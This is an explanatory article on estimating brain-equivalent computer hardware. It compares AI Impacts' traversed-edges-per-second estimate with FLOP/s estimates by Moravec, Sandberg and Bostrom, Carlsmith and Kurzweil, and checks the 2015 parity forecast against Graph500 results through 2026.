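# Measuring brain-equivalent hardware by communication (TEPS) or by arithmetic (FLOP/s)

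## What FLOP/s and TEPS measure, and what "brain-equivalent" means

People who forecast artificial intelligence have long asked how large a computer must be to match a human brain. In their classic forecasts, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil each estimated the brain's capacity in calculations per second, then asked when affordable computers would reach it. In 2015 AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, counted messages instead. Its *Brain performance in TEPS* put the brain at 18 to 640 trillion "traversed edges per second" (TEPS), a unit that comes from a speed test for supercomputers. A machine can be very good at calculating and mediocre at moving information, or the reverse, so the choice of unit can change the answer.

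### The brain as a graph

The human brain contains around 100 billion neurons, cells specialized for sending and receiving signals. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020) gives the standard account of how they signal. A neuron receives signals mainly through branching extensions called dendrites and sends them along a long fiber called the axon. When the voltage across its membrane reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open and the voltage briefly jumps. This jump, called a spike, travels down the axon to the synapses, the junctions where the axon's branches meet other cells. There it can trigger the release of chemicals that raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. Neuroscientists often summarize the expected size of that effect as one number per synapse, the synaptic weight, which changes with the past activity of both neurons.

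In mathematics, a graph is a set of points (nodes) and links between pairs of them (edges). The brain can be treated as a very large graph in which each neuron is a node and each synapse is an edge. A spike arriving at a synapse is then a message crossing an edge, and the brain's total traffic is the number of synapses multiplied by the average number of spikes crossing each synapse per second.

The graph is a simplification. It leaves out signals that Carlsmith lists, including those carried by direct electrical junctions and by chemicals that diffuse widely between cells. AI Impacts also ignores communication inside a single neuron. How much these omissions matter is an open question in neuroscience.

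### FLOP/s and the Linpack test

A computer stores a floating-point number as a string of digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation. One addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers is a floating-point operation, or FLOP. FLOP/s is the number of these operations performed per second. Supercomputers now reach an exaFLOP/s, or 10^18 operations per second.

The TOP500 ranking, published twice a year since 1993, measures FLOP/s with a test called Linpack. The computer solves a dense system of linear equations, one in which nearly every unknown appears in nearly every equation. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* prescribes the method, so that solving n equations takes about (2/3)n³ operations on every machine. The score is that count divided by the time taken. For a million equations the count is about 6.7 × 10^17, so a computer that finished in one second would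 score 0.67 exaFLOP/s.

Linpack performs many operations on each number it stores. A million equations with a million coefficients each have 10^12 coefficients in all, and solving them takes several hundred thousand operations per coefficient. The processor can therefore fetch a block of numbers once and work on it for a long time. LineShine, the Chinese machine that leads the ranking, reaches about 80 percent of its theoretical peak on Linpack, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Its score is 2.198 exaFLOP/s. On HPCG, a companion test with sparse equations, TOP500 (2026) lists the same machine at 22 petaFLOP/s, which is 1 percent of its Linpack score. Most coefficients in sparse equations are zero, so there is little data to reuse, and the same arithmetic units spend most of their time waiting for data.

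### TEPS and the Graph500 test

Graph500, a ranking that began in 2010, goes further and almost removes the arithmetic. Bader, Berry and colleagues (2010), in *Graph 500 Benchmarks 1 (“Search”) and 2 (“Shortest Path”)*, set out the procedure:

1. Generate a random graph. The tester chooses a "scale" s, and the graph gets 2^s nodes and sixteen times as many edges, so that a node has 32 links on average. To place an edge, the generator takes the square table of all possible links, cuts it into quarters, picks one quarter with odds of 57, 19, 19 and 5 percent, and repeats the cut inside it until a single cell remains. The lopsided odds produce a few heavily connected nodes and many sparse ones. The generator then shuffles the node numbers and the list of edges, so that neighbors in the graph are not neighbors in the list.
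2. Build the graph in memory, in whatever form suits the search. The test times this step but keeps it out of the TEPS score.
3. Choose 64 starting nodes at random and run a breadth-first search from each, one search at a time.
4. Check each result. At full size there is no answer sheet to compare with, so the checker looks for contradictions, such as a loop in the search tree or a tree edge that the original graph lacks.
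5. For each search, divide the number of edges in the part of the graph that it reached by the seconds it took. That is the TEPS figure.

The 64 rates are averaged using the harmonic mean, which is the right average for rates. If two searches each cover 100 edges, one in one second and the other in four, their rates are 100 and 25 edges per second. The harmonic mean is 40, which matches the overall rate of 200 edges in five seconds. The ordinary mean, 62.5, would overstate the machine's speed.

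A breadth-first search visits the starting node's neighbors, then their neighbors, and so on. For example, a graph might have six nodes, A to F, and seven edges: A–B, A–C, B–C, B–D, C–E, D–E and E–F. The search starts at A and records the "parent" of each node it discovers, which is the node it reached it from.

| Round | Follows links from | Finds again | Discovers (parent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | none | B (A), C (A) |
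| 2 | B, C | A, B, C | D (B), E (C) |
| 3 | D, E | B, C, D, E | F (E) |
| 4 | F | E | none |

The search outputs the list of parents. Only five of the seven edges end up in the search tree, because B–C and D–E lead to nodes the search had already reached, but all seven count toward the score. If the search took one microsecond, the score would be seven million TEPS.

This task involves hardly any calculation. The machine looks up a node, reads which nodes it links to, and looks those up in turn, at unpredictable addresses. On a graph with trillions of edges, the score depends almost entirely on the speed of those lookups.

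A TEPS score, however, depends on software as well as hardware. The rules let entrants choose their search algorithm, and the score counts every edge in the region reached, even those the program never inspected. AI Impacts' *The cost of TEPS* notes that Sequoia and Mira, two IBM supercomputers near the top of the list in 2014, had scored lower when tested in June 2012, and gives better software as one possible explanation.

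### Bandwidth within a chip and between chips

Graph500's founders came up with the idea at a supercomputing conference in 2009. They thought that by designing for Linpack, computer makers had built machines that calculated far faster than they could move data. Sandia National Laboratories' *New standard proposed for supercomputing* (2010) quotes Richard Murphy, who led the effort, as saying that Linpack "doesn't measure performance for the applications we need", such as searching patient records, security logs and social networks. These applications make huge numbers of small, nearly random requests to distant parts of memory. Murphy wanted the new test to supplement Linpack. Sandia's Rob Leland added that moving data would be the dominant energy problem in exascale machines, ahead of simple computation. The release gives the human cortex, which has 25 billion neurons, each with some 7,000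 connections, as an example of the kind of network the founders had in mind.

Communication bandwidth is the amount of information a system can move per second over a given distance. In LineShine, for example, each processor has 304 cores, 228 megabytes of shared cache on the silicon and 32 gigabytes of fast memory in the same package (Cozma 2026, *TOP500 at ISC'26*). Data moving among these parts travels millimeters or centimeters. Data stored elsewhere has to cross the network of cables and switches that joins the machine's roughly 45,000 processors, and these longer links are slower and use more energy per bit than the short ones.

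Traversing a small graph moves data only short distances. The largest graph in the Graph500 rules has 2^42 nodes and takes up 1.1 petabytes, enough to fill the fast memory of about 35,000 such processors. Because of the shuffling, nearly every edge would connect nodes on different processors.

The November 2025 Graph 500 lists give a rough idea of how much communication between servers reduces performance. *November 2025 Green* (2025), which ranks machines by energy efficiency, includes a single 64-core machine at Hunan University that reached 1,845 GTEPS (billion TEPS) on a graph of 67 million nodes. The overall record is 410,000 GTEPS, set by NVIDIA on a cluster of 8,192 of its graphics processors in just over 1,000 servers, using a graph of 2.2 trillion nodes and 35 trillion edges. That is about 400 GTEPS per server, less than a quarter of the single machine's score. The hardware and software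 also differ, so the ratio does not isolate the effect of the network. Still, a TEPS score is hard to interpret without the size of the graph. Large graphs are the relevant ones for a comparison with the brain, because by AI Impacts' count of synapses, a brain would have at least five times as many edges as NVIDIA's graph.

### Three meanings of "brain-equivalent"

If a computer matches the brain in one of these units, whether it is "equivalent" to a brain depends on which of three claims the word is used to make.

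One is emulation, in which the computer reproduces the brain's mechanisms in software, neuron by neuron or in finer detail. The hardware this takes depends on the level of detail, and nobody knows which level is enough. AI Impacts offers its TEPS figure as a lower bound for emulation, because a computer that simulates every connection and every spike must pass at least as many messages per second as the brain does.

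Another meaning is equal task performance, where the computer must turn the same inputs into equally good outputs by any method, such as producing working code from a description of a software problem. This meaning matters most for forecasts of what AI will be able to do, and "brain-equivalent hardware" without further qualification means hardware sufficient, given the right software, to perform tasks as well as a human brain. The brain is only indirect evidence of how much hardware that is. Carlsmith compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge in the area is made of steel. You can work out how many bricks would do the job of that much steel, but fewer might be enough because the steel bridge may be a wasteful design. Similarly, the TEPS figure is not a lower bound for task performance, because another method might need far less communication than the brain uses,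 though it might also need more.

The weakest claim is that the computer matches an estimate for the brain on one measured resource, either operations per second or edges traversed per second. Of the three claims, it is the only one that readers can check against a published ranking. It can be true even if the computer shares no abilities with a brain, since a machine running Graph500, for example, is only searching a random graph.

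### Running, training and sufficiency

Hardware that can run an AI system may not be enough to create it. Current systems acquire their abilities through training, in which the system runs repeatedly while a program adjusts it. Carlsmith's example is ResNet-152, an image-recognition program that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times more. FLOP here counts operations, while hardware is rated in operations per second. A computer that sustains 10^12 FLOP/s could classify a hundred pictures every second but would need almost four months for the training. Comparisons between a computer and a working brain, in FLOP/s or in TEPS, concern running a system, not training it. A parity date, the year in which brain-equivalent hardware is due to exist or to fall to a stated price, can therefore arrive well before anyone can afford to train a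 system that uses it.

Enough FLOP/s and enough TEPS are each necessary to match the brain, but neither is sufficient alone. Suppose one way of doing a second of the brain's work takes F operations and E edge traversals. A computer that runs at f FLOP/s and t TEPS then needs at least F/f seconds for the operations and at least E/t seconds for the traffic, so the whole job takes at least as long as the larger of the two. If the computer has ten times the FLOP/s it needs but only a tenth of the TEPS, it runs at least ten times too slowly, and adding arithmetic units will not help. Carlsmith's FLOP/s estimates assume adequate memory and bandwidth, and he warns that they do not show which actual computers could do the job.

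The resources a brain simulation needs also depend on its method. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich did not have the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store the synaptic weights of his simulation. So, according to Carlsmith, he had the program regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step, which saved memory but required more computation.

None of these quantities includes the software. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and biologists have had its wiring map since 1986. Any modern computer can easily match a nervous system of that size in TEPS, but when Carlsmith wrote in 2020, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations.

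## The 2015 TEPS estimate and its parity date

AI Impacts got its range of 18 to 640 trillion TEPS by multiplying the brain's number of synapses, 1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14, by the average neuron's firing rate, 0.1 to 2 times per second. The two low figures give 18 trillion spikes through synapses per second, and the two high figures give 640 trillion, about 36 times as many. Most of that spread comes from the firing rate, which is uncertain by a factor of 20, while the synapse count is uncertain by less than a factor of two.

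AI Impacts compared this estimate with Sequoia, the supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that led the Graph500 list in November 2014 with 23,751 GTEPS, or about 24 trillion TEPS. The comparison put the brain somewhere between slightly slower than Sequoia and 27 times as fast.

### From spikes to edges

The calculation needs the average rate at which synapses carry spikes, but it uses the average rate at which neurons fire. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, explains that the synapse rate had proved too hard to find. The two averages differ if neurons that fire often have more or fewer synapses than neurons that fire rarely. Suppose one neuron fires twice a second and another fires once every ten seconds, so that the average over neurons is 1.05 spikes per second. If the faster neuron has 9,000 outgoing synapses and the slower one has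 1,000, the average over synapses is 1.81 spikes per second. If the synapse counts are swapped, it is 0.29. The estimate does not rule out an error of this size in either direction.

The calculation also treats a spike crossing a synapse as equal to a computer following an edge. A spike could carry more information if the receiving neuron is sensitive to exactly when it arrives. This extra information grows slowly as the timing becomes more precise. It takes 10 bits to pick out one of about 1,000 possible moments, and 11 bits for 2,000. One of the people who made the estimate expected the correction to be less than a factor of two. That seems reasonable, since following an edge in Graph500 also involves a sizable message, with the rules of Bader and colleagues setting aside at least 48 bits for each node's number.

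A larger difference is that a Graph500 search only checks whether it has already visited each node it reaches, while a brain simulation has to add the synaptic weight of every arriving spike to the receiving neuron's voltage.

Leaving out signals inside neurons makes the estimate too low, if anything. AI Impacts defends the omission by arguing that essentially all long-distance traffic in the brain runs between neurons, and that long-distance traffic takes more resources. This defense is fair if the aim is to measure the resources needed to move data. It is weaker for an emulation that models each neuron's branches separately, because the computer would have to pass messages that the estimate did not count.

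Finally, a Graph500 node has 32 links on average, while a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400, counting both incoming and outgoing synapses. AI Impacts thinks this makes little difference, because ten connected nodes with ten links each behave much like one node with about ninety links. The total number of edges and how often signals cross them matter more. AI Impacts expects the work of following one edge to rise only with the logarithm of the number of edges, so going from the 35 trillion edges in Sequoia's graph to 320 trillion would add about 7 percent to the work per edge. The brain's graph may even be easier to handle, because if many of its connections are local, a computer could keep neighboring neurons on the same chip. Graph500 shuffles its nodes to prevent this.

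The argument about merging nodes depends on the computer following every edge. The fastest search programs don't, and for them the number of edges per node matters a great deal.

### Edges that the search never reads

An ordinary breadth-first search works forward, reading all the links of the latest batch of discovered nodes. Halfway through a large graph this becomes wasteful, because most of those links lead to nodes the search has already found. A direction-optimizing search then switches to working backward. It reads the links of each undiscovered node one by one until it finds a neighbor in the latest batch. That neighbor becomes the node's parent, so the search can skip the node's remaining links.

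The earlier example graph, with edges A–B, A–C, B–C, B–D, C–E, D–E and E–F, shows the saving. After the first round, the latest batch is B and C. A forward search reads three links from each to discover D and E, which takes six lookups. A backward search starts from the undiscovered vertices D, E and F. It checks D's first link, which leads to B, and E's first link, which leads to C, and can stop there for both. F's only link leads to E, so F remains undiscovered for now. The backward search takes three lookups instead of six, but the final score still includes all seven edges.

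The saving grows with the number of links per node. If a node has 5,000 links and half of them lead to the latest batch, it needs two lookups on average, leaving 4,998 links unread.

Some Graph500 entrants appear to use this method. On the June 2025 list, at least four entries, including Germany's SuperMUC-NG, ran a program with "diropt" in its name, apparently short for "direction-optimizing". For most of the top entries, the list gives the program only as "custom" or names one derived from the program used on Fugaku, Japan's largest supercomputer.

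The scores are better evidence. To read every edge counted in its score of 1,845 GTEPS, the 64-core machine at Hunan University would have had to follow 29 billion edges per second on each core. Processor cores run at a few billion cycles per second, so each core would have needed around ten scattered lookups per cycle, which is not feasible. The machine must have skipped most of the edges counted in its score.

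The benchmark's reference program scores far lower than custom software. NVIDIA publishes sample output from a run of the program on one of its Grace processors, in which the fastest search of a graph with 4.3 billion edges took 1.46 seconds, or about 3 GTEPS. The best single machine at the same graph size in Graph 500's energy-efficiency list scored 1,679 GTEPS with custom software. The hardware also differs, so software does not explain the whole gap, but hardware alone is unlikely to explain a 570-fold difference.

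A brain simulation cannot use this shortcut. A neuron that receives 500 spikes has to respond to all 500, so a program that stopped after the first would get the voltage wrong. TEPS scores therefore overstate how many spikes per second a computer could deliver. The size of the overstatement cannot be calculated from the published lists because they omit the number of edges each program read.

### The forecast: $100 an hour by 2022 to 2029

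AI Impacts' parity date is the year in which hardware with the brain's TEPS would cost $100 an hour, about what a well-paid human earns. Grace reasoned that if matching the brain in TEPS were enough for human-level AI, such AI should be replacing well-paid people by then.

The starting price comes from Sequoia. The laboratory said it had spent about $250 million on the machine, which is $5,704 an hour over an assumed five-year life. Electricity for 7,890 kilowatts, at a cheap industrial rate of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, adds $395 an hour. Dividing the total by 23,751 GTEPS gives $0.26 for one GTEPS running for one hour. Matching a brain takes 18,000 to 640,000 GTEPS, so it would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour.

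The lower of those prices has to fall 47-fold to reach $100, and the higher one 1,700-fold. If prices fall tenfold every four years, a k-fold fall takes 4 × log₁₀(k) years, which is 6.7 years for the lower price and 12.9 for the higher. AI Impacts' headline gives this as "seven to fourteen years", although the page's body says seven to thirteen. Counted from 2015, the headline range is 2022 to 2029.

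AI Impacts was able to price five machines, including Sequoia. The other four ranged from $0.09 per GTEPS-hour for Mira to $4.75 for China's Tianhe-2. Some of this spread arose because Tianhe-2 ran the test on only 6 percent of its cores, and counting only the cost of those cores lowered its price to $0.30. Mira's price was doubtful because it was projected before the purchase.

Errors in the starting price don't move the date much, because the date depends on the logarithm of the price. Using Mira's figure would bring it forward by just under two years. AI Impacts left staff, buildings and software out of the price. One presentation it found suggested that the full cost of a supercomputer could be more than five times the hardware cost. AI Impacts doubted that this applied to running AI, and even a factor of five would delay parity by only about three years.

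The assumed rate of price decline matters much more, and AI Impacts had almost no data on it. Graph500 was only a few years old. Its top score had risen about 3,000-fold in the first two years, partly because owners were testing existing machines for the first time, and then gone flat. AI Impacts therefore used the trend for FLOP/s per dollar, which had grown tenfold roughly every four years for 25 years, on the grounds that top machines had a fairly steady ratio of TEPS to FLOP/s. Grace called the rate a "fairly wild guess". If prices took eight years to fall tenfold instead of four, the forecast would shift to between 2028 and 2041.

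### Speed: most of the range reached

Sequoia had passed the low end of the brain range before AI Impacts published the estimate. Japan's K computer later overtook Sequoia, and K's successor, Fugaku, took the record in 2020. In June 2025 Fugaku led the Graph500 list for the eleventh time in a row, with about 204 trillion TEPS, according to *Fugaku Tops Graph500 Ranking* (2025) by RIKEN, the research institute that runs the machine.

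The table gives the size of each graph along with the score. It includes an earlier Fugaku result from another Graph500 list, from about 2023.

| System | List | Edges in graph | GTEPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia | November 2014 | 35 trillion | 23,751 |
| Fugaku | about 2023 | 70 trillion | 138,867 |
| Fugaku | June 2025 | 141 trillion | 204,068 |
| NVIDIA cluster | November 2025 | 35 trillion | 410,000 |
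| Hunan University, one machine | November 2025 | 1.1 billion | 1,845 |
| Human brain (AI Impacts) | 2015 estimate | 180–320 trillion | 18,000–640,000 |

Fugaku's 2025 run is the closest match to a brain. Its graph had 44 to 78 percent as many edges as the brain has synapses, and each search took about 0.7 seconds. Fugaku therefore searched the whole graph about 1.4 times per second, which is within AI Impacts' range of 0.1 to 2 spikes per synapse per second.

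NVIDIA set its record on a graph a quarter of that size. In June 2025 the same cluster entered with 512 servers and reached 127 trillion TEPS. In November it used twice as many servers and scored more than three times as high, so the score per server rose about 60 percent with the same type of chip. NVIDIA credits its result largely to new software that lets the graphics processors exchange messages without going through the ordinary processors.

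The June 2026 ranking put the NVIDIA cluster first, the Chinese machine LineShine second and Fugaku third, according to *スパコンランキングの結果概要* (2026), a summary by Japan's science ministry, MEXT. If the NVIDIA cluster and Fugaku kept their earlier scores, LineShine scored between 204 and 410 trillion TEPS.

At face value, computers have passed most of the estimated range for the brain. The middle of the range on a logarithmic scale is 107 trillion TEPS, which Fugaku had passed by about 2023. NVIDIA's record is 64 percent of the top of the range. The unread edges weaken this conclusion, but computers have probably still passed the low estimate. If NVIDIA's program had read only one edge in ten, for example, it would still have followed 41 trillion edges per second, more than twice that estimate.

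A simulation that handles actual spikes would avoid this problem, and one now exists at roughly the right size. Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, describes CerebroSim, a program that simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 of LineShine's servers. A current supercomputer can therefore hold and run a network of nearly brain size. The report doesn't show whether the machine matches the brain's speed, because it omits the neurons' firing rate and the time the machine needs to simulate one second of activity. With those two numbers, anyone could calculate the spikes delivered per second and compare them with AI Impacts' range.

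### Price: far behind the forecast

If the price of a GTEPS-hour had fallen tenfold every four years, it would have dropped about 420-fold between May 2015 and November 2025, to $0.0006. Hardware matching the brain's estimated TEPS would then have cost $11 to $400 an hour.

NVIDIA's run can be used to check this. Each of its 8,192 H100 chips contributed about 50 GTEPS, so matching the brain at that rate takes between 360 and 12,800 chips. The cost depends on the hourly price of an H100, which varies with the provider and contract length. The first three rows below use round prices for illustration, and the last shows the price that would have made the forecast exactly right.

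| Price of one H100 per hour | Cost per GTEPS-hour | Cost of a brain's TEPS per hour | Fall since 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | $0.08 | $1,400–$51,000 | 3-fold |
| $2 | $0.04 | $720–$26,000 | 6.5-fold |
| $1 | $0.02 | $360–$13,000 | 13-fold |
| $0.03 | $0.0006 | $11–$400 | 420-fold |

Cloud companies charge dollars per hour for an H100. The electricity alone costs more than the forecast price. An H100 draws up to 700 watts at full load, which costs 3.5 cents an hour at AI Impacts' own rate of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour.

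This comparison somewhat understates the fall in the cost of TEPS, because a rental price also covers buildings, staff and profit, which AI Impacts left out of Sequoia's cost. But even if the rent is $2 and only a fifth of it pays for hardware and power, the cost has fallen about 32-fold since 2015, less than a tenth of the fall AI Impacts expected. Newer chips may offer more TEPS per dollar than the H100s installed in this cluster in 2023, but they would need to be many times better to match the forecast.

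An H100 would have to rent for 28 cents an hour to bring the low end of the brain range to $100 an hour, and for less than one cent to bring the high end to that price. The early part of AI Impacts' window has therefore passed without price parity on this hardware. To reach parity at the high end by 2029, the rental price would have to fall more than a hundredfold from any price of $1 or above.

Scores from small graphs give a much lower price. Ten machines like the one at Hunan University have a combined score of 18,450 GTEPS, just above the low estimate for the brain. Even at $100,000 each, they would cost about $23 an hour over five years, plus a few cents an hour for electricity. But each machine searched a graph with only 1.1 billion edges, and the brain has at least 160,000 times as many synapses. Adding the ten scores also assumes that the machines never need to communicate, whereas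 if a brain were divided among them, spikes would constantly cross between them.

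## Estimates of the brain in operations per second

Published estimates of the brain's computing power span a far wider range than the TEPS estimate does. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* collects figures from 10^12 to 10^28 operations per second. Much of the spread comes from disagreement about how much of the brain's machinery a computer would have to copy.

### Moravec: scaling up the retina

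Moravec tried to avoid copying neurons at all. He looked for a part of the brain whose job robots could already do, and chose the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, starts from the optic nerve, which has about a million fibers. Each fiber signals an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images per second. Robot vision programs of the time needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes

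10^6 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images per second = 10^9 instructions per second.

Moravec estimated the whole brain at 10^14 instructions per second by scaling up from the retina, since the brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume. He expected machines this fast to cost about $1,000 in the 2020s. He chose that price because humanlike robots would make economic sense only if they cost less than humans.

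Moravec checked the result against Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its specialized chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running 3 × 10^12 instructions per second, a thirtieth of his estimate for a brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured that fraction, so the check adds little support for the estimate.

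The estimate works out to only 1,000 instructions per second per neuron, which Moravec admitted is probably too few to simulate one. He had in mind efficient programs that do the work of a thousand neurons at a time, so his figure is for the computing power needed to match the brain's performance on tasks rather than to emulate it.

Moravec also argued that AI had improved at the pace researchers got faster computers, citing chess and speech recognition among other fields. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, objected that many AI researchers had avoided those fields because progress in them seemed to depend on computer speed. Researchers in other fields thought they lacked knowledge, which faster hardware might not supply. Moravec answered that computer power set the pace of progress under the conditions of the time, though other factors could do so in extreme cases.

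In the same exchange, Anders Sandberg criticized the scaling from retina to brain. He argued that the retina is highly optimized, unusually uniform, and necessarily flat, while the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that could do much more computing in the same space. He preferred to scale by the number of neurons, and estimated that the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's figure might be one or two orders of magnitude too small. This looks like a slip, because a multiplier smaller than Moravec's 100,000 gives a lower estimate, which implies that Moravec's figure is too large.

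Sandberg's second calculation gave a higher number. He divided the cortex into about 10^8 columns of neurons, each linked to about 1 percent of the others, which makes 10^14 links. At 100 spikes per second and one instruction per spike, the total is 10^16 instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's estimate.

Moravec defended using volume as the measure on evolutionary grounds. Two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one neuron twice the size, so evolution should maximize computation per unit of volume, whatever the number of neurons. He accepted that the retina might be more or less computationally dense than the rest of the brain. He rejected counts of spikes because the same number of switching events can produce very different amounts of useful computation: "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it." The same objection applies to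 AI Impacts' count of spikes through synapses, if the aim is to match what the brain can do.

Moravec had also found that an instruction count can be a poor measure of performance when communication is slow. In 1992 he tried half a dozen ways of running a robot-mapping program on a machine with 4,096 processors. Communication delays limited it to about 40 million instructions per second, the same as two of his desktop workstations.

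Moravec's forecast of hardware prices has held up fairly well. By Carlsmith's figures, a graphics chip capable of 10^14 FLOP/s cost about $10,000 in 2020, which was within a factor of ten of Moravec's target price at the start of the decade he forecast. However, FLOP/s are not the same as general-purpose instructions, and the chip reaches its full speed only on suitable work. In an earlier version, from 1988, Moravec forecast that 10^13 operations per second would cost $1,000 by the 2030s. *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (Gwern, 2026) calls that version "remarkably accurate".

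### Sandberg and Bostrom: three levels of emulation

Ten years after that exchange, Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to emulate a brain in real time. Their estimates range from 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons to 10^43 FLOP/s for a model of individual molecules. Participants in a workshop on brain emulation thought the necessary level of detail lay between a "spiking neural network", which tracks when each neuron fires, and the "metabolome", which also tracks the chemicals inside cells. The "electrophysiology" level, which tracks electrical currents through the parts of each neuron, is between those two.

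| Level of emulation | FLOP/s | Year, supercomputer trend | Year, commodity trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | 10^18 | 2019 | 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | 10^22 | 2033 | 2068 |
| Metabolome | 10^25 | 2044 | 2087 |

The years are listed under the heading "Earliest year, $1 million", which most naturally means the first year in which $1 million would buy a computer that fast. If the computer lasts five years, $1 million comes to about $23 an hour, a stricter limit than AI Impacts' $100 an hour.

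The gaps between the years in each column depend on how fast prices are expected to fall. The increase from 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP/s takes 14 years on the supercomputer trend and 26 on the commodity trend, or 3.5 and 6.5 years for each tenfold improvement. The choice of trend affects the date about as much as the choice of level does. The simplest of the three emulations is projected for 2042 on the commodity trend, only two years before the most detailed one on the supercomputer trend.

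The hardware was not available for $1 million by the earliest projected date. At the 2020 price of $10,000 for 10^14 FLOP/s, $1 million bought 10^16 FLOP/s, 1 percent of the 10^18 FLOP/s that the spiking network needs.

The main weakness is the choice of level, which rests on an informal poll of attendees at a workshop on emulation. Carlsmith suspects strong selection effects in the poll. He also thinks the 10^18 figure is inconsistent with the method used for the rest of the table. The factors he lists, 10^15 synapses, 10 operations per update and 1,000 updates per second, multiply to 10^19.

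### Carlsmith: operations per spike

Carlsmith wrote his 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to forecast AI. He used FLOP/s chiefly because his colleague Ajeya Cotra needed a figure in that unit for her own forecast. Focusing on FLOP/s also limited the scope of a broad project, and the supply of FLOP/s had contributed to recent progress in AI. His impression was that arithmetic is often not the scarce resource in AI and brain modeling. He assumed adequate memory and bandwidth, which let him study arithmetic separately, but he ruled out enough memory for a program to look up every answer in a giant table.

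His main approach, the "mechanistic method", budgets for the brain's signals:

1. Multiply 10^14 to 10^15 synapses by an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second. This gives 10^13 to 10^15 spikes through synapses per second.
2. Allow 1 to 100 FLOP for each spike. The result is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s.

One FLOP per spike is enough if a spike only adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage. That operation can be less precise than a standard 32-bit FLOP, because most estimates Carlsmith found put a synapse's strength at only a few bits of precision. The upper figure of 100 covers an estimate by the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar, who allowed 40 FLOP per spike for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds. The rest allows for anything else the simple model misses.

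This estimate counts no operations for a synapse unless a spike is crossing it. A simulation that updates every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike is crossing it, needs 10^17 to 10^18 updates per second, before counting the operations in each update. Sandberg and Bostrom counted updates this way, which explains much of the gap between their lowest figure in the table and Carlsmith's range.

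The neuron's decision to fire could also cost more than the synapses do. There are thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses, but a program may have to recalculate each neuron's voltage every millisecond. The cost depends on which model of a neuron is good enough:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for 10^11 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire (adds up inputs until a threshold) | 5,000–13,000 | 5 × 10^14 – 1.3 × 10^15 |
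| Hodgkin-Huxley (equations for the channels in the membrane) | about 10^6 | about 10^17 |
| Recent deep networks fitted to neurons | 10^7–10^10 | 10^18–10^21 |

The last row is the most serious challenge to the range. One of those networks needed seven layers to reproduce the output of a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron. But this shows only that a large network is sufficient, and a model that uses less compute might do nearly as well. Neuroscientists can't settle this yet because, for most circuits, they don't know what task a neuron performs, so they can't test whether a simplified version still performs it.

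Carlsmith checked his range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s with two other methods. One of them, the "functional method", takes a part of the brain whose job machines can roughly do and scales up the computation the machines use to the whole brain, as Moravec did. Carlsmith gave these estimates less weight, but he took the ones based on the visual cortex as weak evidence that his range is not much too low.

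The "limit method" starts from the brain's energy supply. Landauer's principle sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit of information. Sandberg calculated in 2016 that the brain's 20 watts could power at most about 2 × 10^22 irreversible operations per second. Converting this limit into a maximum number of FLOP/s requires an assumption about how many FLOP it takes to replace each operation. Carlsmith found arguments of this kind persuasive but not airtight.

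Overall, he judged it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He thought there was a less than 10 percent chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required. Both are judgements about how much is enough, and the minimum could be far lower.

### The same spikes in two units

Grace introduced the TEPS figure as "a new answer" to an old question. The unit was new, and so was the comparison with Graph500 machines. The brain's side of the calculation was much older. If N is the number of synapses, r the average number of spikes crossing each one per second, and c the FLOP allowed per spike, then

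TEPS = N × r

FLOP/s = N × r × c.

The synaptic FLOP/s estimate is the TEPS estimate multiplied by c. Carlsmith took his firing rate largely from AI Impacts, lowering only the top of its range, from 2 spikes per second to 1. Putting AI Impacts' synapse counts and firing rates into his formula gives 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^16 FLOP/s, almost exactly his range. The agreement between the two estimates is therefore not evidence that either is right, because an error in the synapse count N or the firing rate r would change both by the same factor.

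Spikes use energy, which limits how often neurons can fire. Carlsmith cites the neuroscientist Peter Lennie, who calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex average about 0.16 spikes per second. Lennie got 0.94 when he deliberately underestimated the energy each spike uses, and found that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally does. If 0.94 is the most the brain can sustain, the top of AI Impacts' range falls from 640 trillion to about 300 trillion TEPS, and the top of the FLOP/s range also falls.

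Kurzweil made the same count in the early 1990s. *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence* put the brain at 2 × 10^16 "neuron connections per second" and treated each as one calculation. He later broke this figure down into 100 trillion connections, each making 200 calculations per second. His estimate differs from the TEPS estimate almost entirely because of the firing rate. With AI Impacts' firing rates in place of the 200, his method yields 10 trillion to 200 trillion calculations per second, which overlaps most of the TEPS range on a logarithmic scale.

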